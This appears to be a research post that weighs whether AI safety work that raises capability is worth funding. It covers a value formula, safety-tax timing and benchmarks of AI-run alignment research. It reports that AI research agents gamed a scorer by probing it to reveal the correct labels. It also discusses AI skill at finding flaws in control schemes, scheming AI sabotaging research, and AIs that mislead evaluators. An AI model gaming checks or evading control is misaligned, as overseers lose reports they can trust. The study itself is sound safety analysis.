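The original argument contains a tension. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that capability research is not neglected, so safety researchers can rely on others to do it. adamk and colleagues write that capabilities will "inevitably improve". If so, a safety project that slightly raises general capability makes little difference to when dangerous models arrive. It is inconsistent to treat a particular capability gain as inevitable when forecasting what scale will fix, but as avoidable when counting a project's side effects.

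The best defence of a strict rule against any measurable gain in general capability is that people are bad judges of their own work. A comment under *a note about differential technological development* observes that most of the ways research could help alignment have not happened yet, so researchers can reach any conclusion about the net effect of their work and will tend to reach a flattering one. A strict rule is harder to bend, but it is also unpopular. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, in which about 70% disagreed with the statement that alignment research should not be done if it has some probability of advancing capabilities. The respondents were judging their own field, so their disagreement may reflect this bias as much as any flaw in the rule.

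Gains also vary widely in how likely they are to happen anyway. *A note about differential technological development* argues that mainstream research usually has a small effect on timing, because someone else is likely to have the same idea a few months or years later. Unusual research is less likely to speed up AI, but if it does, the effect could be large.

A comment on *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* applies similar reasoning to what models learn. AI companies are already trying as hard as they can to improve models' general skills, so outsiders add little. The commenter worries more about skills that would help an AI take control and that no company is trying to train, such as finding flaws in control schemes (arrangements meant to stop an untrustworthy AI from doing damage). If a safety project taught models this skill, they might not have learned it otherwise.

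A project can teach a model something dangerous without changing its scores in mathematics and science. A rule based only on such general capability scores is therefore too strict about common skills and too lenient about rare ones.

### Safety work that companies would pay for

Useful work on robustness or honesty almost always has commercial value. Companies hesitate to deploy systems that fail on unusual inputs or confidently state falsehoods, so fixing these faults makes AI products easier to sell. If safety researchers avoided everything that helps the industry, they would give up much of the work that reduces harm.

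Training on human feedback is the usual example. Safety researchers did much of the early work on it, and it helped make ChatGPT a usable product, which drew a lot of money into AI. Safety researchers still disagree about whether the method is to blame for that investment. The decision to release ChatGPT free to the public may have mattered more.

One reply is that commercial value is different from general capability. A model that stops misleading its users is worth more to a company even if it reasons no better. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and recommend that safety researchers concentrate on the last two because accuracy is a capability. Robustness can also be separate from capability. Ren and colleagues tested image classifiers against PGD, an attack that makes tiny changes to a picture to cause a mistake. Among 63 models trained to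 withstand such attacks, robustness had a −41.8% correlation with ordinary accuracy.

This reply addresses the objection that all useful safety work makes models more intelligent, but not the objection that safer products attract investment, which then pays for more capable models. That could happen in principle, but it would be strange to reject a safety method because it makes products more appealing, since the same reasoning would count against almost anything that made AI less harmful.

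If companies will pay to fix a fault, they may fix it without outside help, whether or not it shrinks as models scale. A fund that supports work on everyday false statements competes with every company that sells a chatbot, so its money is better spent on faults that customers rarely notice. Hendrycks and Mazeika list several signs that others will neglect a problem, including that it involves rare disasters or harms spread thinly over many people.

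A funder therefore needs to know whether developers will fix a problem without outside funding, as well as whether scale will fix it. Jailbreak resistance may need deliberate work in every generation of models but not charitable funding, because developers have their own reasons to do that work. But a company may not make even a cheap, easy correction if nobody would pay for the result.

### Default gains can come too late

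Even a fault that scale will certainly fix may cause harm before then. Suppose models become able to cause serious harm when their capability score reaches 50, but a certain fault becomes rare only at 70. Models that score between 50 and 70 can then cause serious harm and still often have the fault. Building stronger models faster shortens that dangerous period, but it doesn't make a model at 50 any safer, and it leaves less time to prepare. Targeted work that made the fault rare at 45 would remove the period. The correlation between capability and safety could be close to perfect with or without that work.

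Hendrycks and Mazeika give two further reasons for starting early. They cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Adding safety features late is expensive and sometimes impossible. They also argue that decision-makers in a crisis use whatever ideas are already available. If researchers have developed a reliable way to detect unusual inputs by then, regulators can require it.

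The argument for working on problems that scale will not fix is that researchers are scarce, and a permanent fault has longer to do harm than one that scale will fix in two years. Other things being equal, the permanent fault should come first, but the temporary one may matter more if the most dangerous period falls within those two years. Forecasts should therefore include a date or capability level, as well as whether scale will make a fault better or worse.

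*A note about differential technological development* uses timing to argue for more caution about capability. Its central distinction is between research that many people can do in parallel and research that has to happen in sequence. Observing how current models behave can mostly be done in parallel, but working out the right concepts for understanding minds mostly has to happen in sequence, because each generation of researchers may have to grow up with the last generation's flawed ideas before it can replace them.

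The post illustrates this with a simplified case in which part of the necessary work takes 25 years however many people join in. If advanced AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that brings it forward by 2 years leaves too little, which is fatal even if the project also completes all 900 person-years of the work that can be divided among people. The post concludes that "two units of alignment progress for one unit of capabilities progress" is usually a bad trade.

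The arithmetic is right, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that the project brings advanced AI as much as 2 years closer. A project that sped up AI by 1% would shorten 26 years to about 25.7, which is still enough. The other is that the time until advanced AI is close to the time the work requires. If advanced AI is only 5 years away, 25 years of sequential work will not be finished with or without the project, and parallel work may be the only option left. The argument is strongest for large capability advances when theory is both necessary and nearly complete.

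### Comparing three projects

A rough formula shows which of these disagreements would change a funding decision:

value = d + p × c × (s − h)

- d is the direct safety gain, counting only what would not have come in time anyway.
- c is the gain in capability.
- p is the share of that gain that would not have come anyway.
- s is the safety benefit of each unit of capability.
- h is the hazard that each unit adds in other ways, such as misuse.

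The value is in units of expected harm, as are d, s and h. With d = 1, c = 2, s = 3 and p = 1, the formula reproduces the uncapped results for the made-up project in the section on synergy.

The argument about scale concerns d, because a safety gain that stronger models would have brought without the project doesn't count. The argument about inevitable progress concerns p, because it depends on how much capability would have advanced without the project.

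Now suppose a funder can afford one of three equally expensive projects, all with invented numbers:

- Honesty: train models to admit rare kinds of rule-breaking (d = 3, c = 0).
- Robustness: train agents to resist hidden instructions, which also makes them more useful (d = 6, c = 2).
- Reasoning: improve general reasoning so that models apply safety rules more carefully (d = 1, c = 10).

If s is 3 for every project, their values are:

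| p | h | Honesty | Robustness | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 6.2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 3 | 5.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | −9 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | −19 |

When p is 1, changing the hazard estimate can reverse the whole ranking. At h = 2, reasoning comes first and honesty last, and at h = 5 the two swap places. People who disagree about how dangerous capability is will then disagree about almost every project.

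When p is 0.1, robustness is the better choice in both rows, and would remain so unless h exceeded 18. So two funders with very different fears about capability could support the same project. A rule based on the ratio of safety to capability would choose honesty every time, which is correct only in the last row.

A change in the direct gain can also reverse the ranking. If AI companies would have done two-thirds of the robustness work themselves, the robustness project's direct gain, d, falls from 6 to 2. With p = 0.1 and h = 4, the project is then worth 1.8, less than the honesty project. The funder's choice changes even though the estimate of how dangerous capability is stays the same.

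Using one p and one h for every kind of capability can also mislead. Suppose a project raises general mathematical skill by 10 units, 2% of which would not have happened otherwise, and each unit has a safety benefit of 3 and a hazard (h) of 4. The project's side effect is 10 × 0.02 × (3 − 4) = −0.2. Another project teaches a model to find flaws in control schemes. It adds only 1 unit of capability, but no one else would have added it, and its hazard is 8. Even if its safety benefit is also 3, its side effect is 1 × 1 × (3 − 8) = −5, which is 25 times as bad.

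The formula adds up gains and losses, so it can't represent a threshold like the 25 years of sequential research, where losing a little time does no harm unless it leaves too little to finish the work. It also treats the estimates as known. For ordinary safety projects at a time of intense competition, p is probably small, and improving the estimate of d would be most useful. Researchers can apply the same safety training to models of several sizes, as Gu and colleagues did with two, and check how much of the benefit remains as the models grow. For projects that teach models unusual skills, p may be close to 1, and a funder needs an estimate of the hazard before the work begins.

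## Is it worth speeding up capabilities that help safety research?

So far, a gain through capability has meant that one model becomes more capable and therefore behaves more safely. But a more capable model can also do safety research, and its results can make a different model safer:

*capability of today's AI → safety research → safety of the next AI*

Today's AI can do both safety and capability research, so its capability is a common cause of the next model's safety and capability. The two will tend to rise together across generations even if the next model's own capability doesn't make it safer.

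If this path is strong, a rule against projects that raise capability could be a mistake, because some capabilities might be worth advancing early.

### The case for advancing some capabilities early

Supporters want AI to get better at skills that are bottlenecks for safety research, such as philosophical reasoning, strategic judgement and other work on questions whose answers can't be checked. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, for example, argue that an AI must be good at AI research, good at messy conceptual work and broadly aligned before people can hand safety research over to it. They think the handover is safer with a less capable AI, so AI should gain these skills before its general capability advances much further. Wei Dai makes a related case for strategic competence, which might help people arrange a pause in AI development.

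Outsiders can add little to skills that AI companies already train intensively, such as mathematics, but they might considerably improve a model's philosophical reasoning with something as simple as recordings of philosophers' discussions. Reasoning better about what an AI should value also doesn't obviously make a model better at designing a new AI.

*Anti-Slop Interventions?* suggests that a disaster could plausibly come from AI work that looks right but is wrong ("slop"), rather than from an AI that deliberately deceives people. If so, capability and safety researchers both want more reliable AI work.

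### Why the ratio of speeds matters

*AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) explains when such acceleration would help. It uses "safety tax" to mean how much people need to invest in safety to stay safe at a given level of technology, which is broader than the capability lost in safety training. The tax rises if AI automates capability research faster than safety research, and falls if safety research gets ahead.

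Suppose dangerous systems are 6 years away at today's pace of capability research. Preparing for them takes 4 years of safety research, then 1 year of legislation and inspections that AI can't speed up.

| Speed of capability research | Speed of safety research | Dangerous systems arrive after | Preparation ends after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | Today's | 6 years | 5 years |
| 3 times | 3 times | 2 years | 2.3 years |
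| 3 times | 6 times | 2 years | 1.7 years |
| 6 times | 6 times | 1 year | 1.7 years |

If both kinds of research triple in speed, safety research finishes four months late instead of a year early. Then doubling the speed of safety research solves the problem, but only if capability research doesn't speed up further. If capability research also reaches six times its present speed, safety research will finish late however much it speeds up, because its last step still takes a year.

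Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as smart as people could not easily gain enough power to threaten humanity's existence. By the time AI is far smarter than people, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of making it safe. In between, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and much weaker at others. Cotton-Barratt thinks capability research is more likely than safety research to get ahead, because it has better metrics and probably needs less philosophical skill.

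In a reply to a reader, Cotton-Barratt describes the skill more narrowly than "philosophy" suggests, as reasoning well about complex questions that have factual answers nobody can yet test. One such question is whether a new AI would do something that well-informed people would regard as terrible. Developers could select for this skill by testing models on toy problems whose answers the developers know.

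### The same skills may speed up capability research

One objection is that capability researchers need many of the same skills, including judgement about untested ideas when they invent new model designs. Techniques also spread. Asking a model to think step by step looked like a harmless way to get better answers, but it helped lead to today's reasoning models. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* therefore argues that anyone who advances capabilities on purpose to help alignment needs much stronger evidence than usual.

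*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one shared skill, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. In the study, 20 models and 24 human experts worked on open-ended AI research problems. They chose the experiments, and the same AI programmer ran them for everyone, so coding skill made little difference. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics processor. A model was twice as efficient as the best expert if it took 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert all 40.

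Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. So the best models have mainly become faster at reaching a good result, which is a smaller change than the three-month figure suggests.

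This evidence is mostly about capability research. The eight tasks include choosing training data and pretraining language models, and only one listed topic, training models to withstand adversarial prompts, is clearly about safety. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that are easy to verify. When they put their trend into an existing forecast of AI progress, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. A safety funder has no reason to pay to improve this skill, since it is improving quickly anyway and brings dangerous systems closer.

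Another benchmark with a similar name, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tests something closer to what the supporters want. It measures how often models agree with experienced safety researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals is better. It uses 92 pairs on which a researcher was confident after discussion and gave the two proposals clearly different scores. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing, although both were among the best models at general tasks.

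Each model's result is uncertain by about 10 points, so the ranking of models means little. But the low scores suggest that general capability alone has not given models good judgement about safety research, which supports the claim that this judgement needs separate work. They don't show that improving it would leave capability research unaffected. Researchers could check by training a model to judge safety proposals and then running it on TasteVal. If its TASTE score rose and its TasteVal efficiency did not, the skills these measure would be at least partly separable.

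### Which research AI will automate first

An informal forecast from early 2026 predicted which fields would be the first to progress ten times faster because of AI. It rated five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with 10 meaning easiest to speed up. The table shows the average ratings for each group.

| Factor | Weight | Safety research | Capability research |
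|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour, not computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering, not new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by a scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Data to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

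The forecast is that most capability research will speed up first. Research on pretraining algorithms is the exception, because the experiments need so much computing power. Alignment theory will speed up last, because it is hard to tell whether anyone is making progress.

The ratings combine one person's judgement, after about a week's work, with those of three AI models. The averages are no more reliable than those guesses, but they still help show which guess matters most. If safety research had feedback as clear as capability research does, the gap of 1.24 would shrink to about 0.06. Removing the risk of sabotage would leave most of the gap. The gap would close if computing power had a little more than twice its current weight, which wouldn't be absurd while companies are competing for chips.

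One reader of the forecast argued that feedback on capability will get worse. Properly testing an AI that can do a week's work takes a week, and such tests will soon take months. Safety researchers already rely on shorter tests, because they can't run the natural long one, which would be to give an AI enough power to take over and see whether it does. However, pretraining loss still gives capability researchers a quick measure of one kind of progress, and some safety failures may also appear only when an AI works for days.

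### What AI researchers have done for alignment

Two 2026 projects connected with Anthropic measured AI-produced safety research directly. Both chose problems with a score.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. This stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. The measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

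share recovered = (new method − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80% if trained on correct answers. A new method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap between them. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The AI agents, which had the code for those methods, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

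That comparison makes the agents look better than they were, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some exploited this by changing one answer at a time and watching the score, which revealed the correct labels. Others found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so they didn't need the weak model. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. They also tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system, and it improved results by only half a point, which could be noise.

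The later project is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. For every fault, the top method also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

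Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result shows that AI can search through many methods quickly, but not that an agent has better ideas than a person who can run experiments.

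These gains depended on the researcher's capability. The treated models' own capability is an unlikely explanation, because their scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases. Those falls also suggest that the treatment may have made the models less capable, a loss known as a safety tax. The project's check can't rule this out, because it could miss losses of up to about 11 points.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that was slightly more capable than Sonnet but had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet's training data was designed to raise that same score, so the true gap may be larger. Even so, an AI did a useful part of the alignment training for a model at least as capable as itself,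 and this path depends on AI being able to do that.

### Results that nobody can score

Much of safety research can't be measured by a score. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AIs doing this research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe without intending to deceive them. Someone has to judge, for example, what an honesty test on today's model implies about a more powerful one, and people often get such questions wrong. If an AI is trained to win human approval, its mistakes will tend to be ones that people don't notice.

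Combining results is a further problem. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all five miss it only 0.03% of the time. If copies of one AI designed the tests and share a blind spot, all five could miss it as much as 20% of the time. Someone who assumed independence would then understate the risk by a factor of more than 600, even though each test was reported correctly.

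Scientists in other fields correct such errors by trying things and seeing what fails. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that the direct test of a method for controlling a superintelligence is to build one, which is unsafe if the method is wrong. Capability researchers can usually test their methods without this risk.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful about experimental alignment research. It argues that this work resembles ordinary science, which people evaluate fairly well, and that AI experimenters could then test and improve the AIs that do conceptual work. The argument seems right for faults that researchers can deliberately create in a model and then try to detect. But Bowkis and colleagues note that even routine experiments involve judgement calls, such as which behaviour to look for, and thousands of small choices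 can together distort a conclusion even if no single choice would.

Tests on less tidy work also support caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarized an earlier round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. On research tasks, the six newer models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a system that might review other AIs' safety research. Although these were not safety tasks, assessing safety also requires recognizing which results matter.

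### What this means for human research now

AI assistance weakens the case for paying people to do work that can be scored reliably. Chen and colleagues put an agent's running cost at about $4 an hour and paid a researcher $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding graphics processors, which is less than one researcher costs for eight hours. A person who spends next year adjusting training methods for a well-measured fault such as sycophancy will probably produce little that agents could not. The case for paying people still holds when a fault could cause serious harm before anyone assigns agents to it.

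The same results strengthen the case for having people build better tests. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations, and their agents' tricks show why. A test can direct thousands of hours of AI work, which may be wasted or produce false confidence if the test is bad. The early-2026 forecast also supports this case, because poor feedback accounts for nearly all of its gap between safety and capability research.

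People also need to find out whether an AI that does research is trustworthy before they rely on its findings, since they can't find this out by asking the same AI. Work that takes a fixed amount of time, such as legislation, becomes more urgent if AI is about to speed up other work.

The value of human conceptual research is harder to judge. This work is worth more now if AI remains poor at it until dangerous systems arrive, or if people can't check what AI produces. It is worth less if models soon become both good at it and trustworthy, and there is still time to use the results. The TASTE scores suggest the higher value for now, but the test was small and the field changes a lot in a year.

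Advancing selected capabilities is a riskier way to improve the ratio of speeds than giving safety researchers more of the existing resources. The early-2026 forecast suggests that a company could use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. Reserving computing power for safety research would also help. Neither measure requires a more capable model.

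If those measures are not enough, the best skills to speed up are those that companies neglect. However, any harm from such a skill counts fully against the decision to speed it up, because nobody else would have advanced it.
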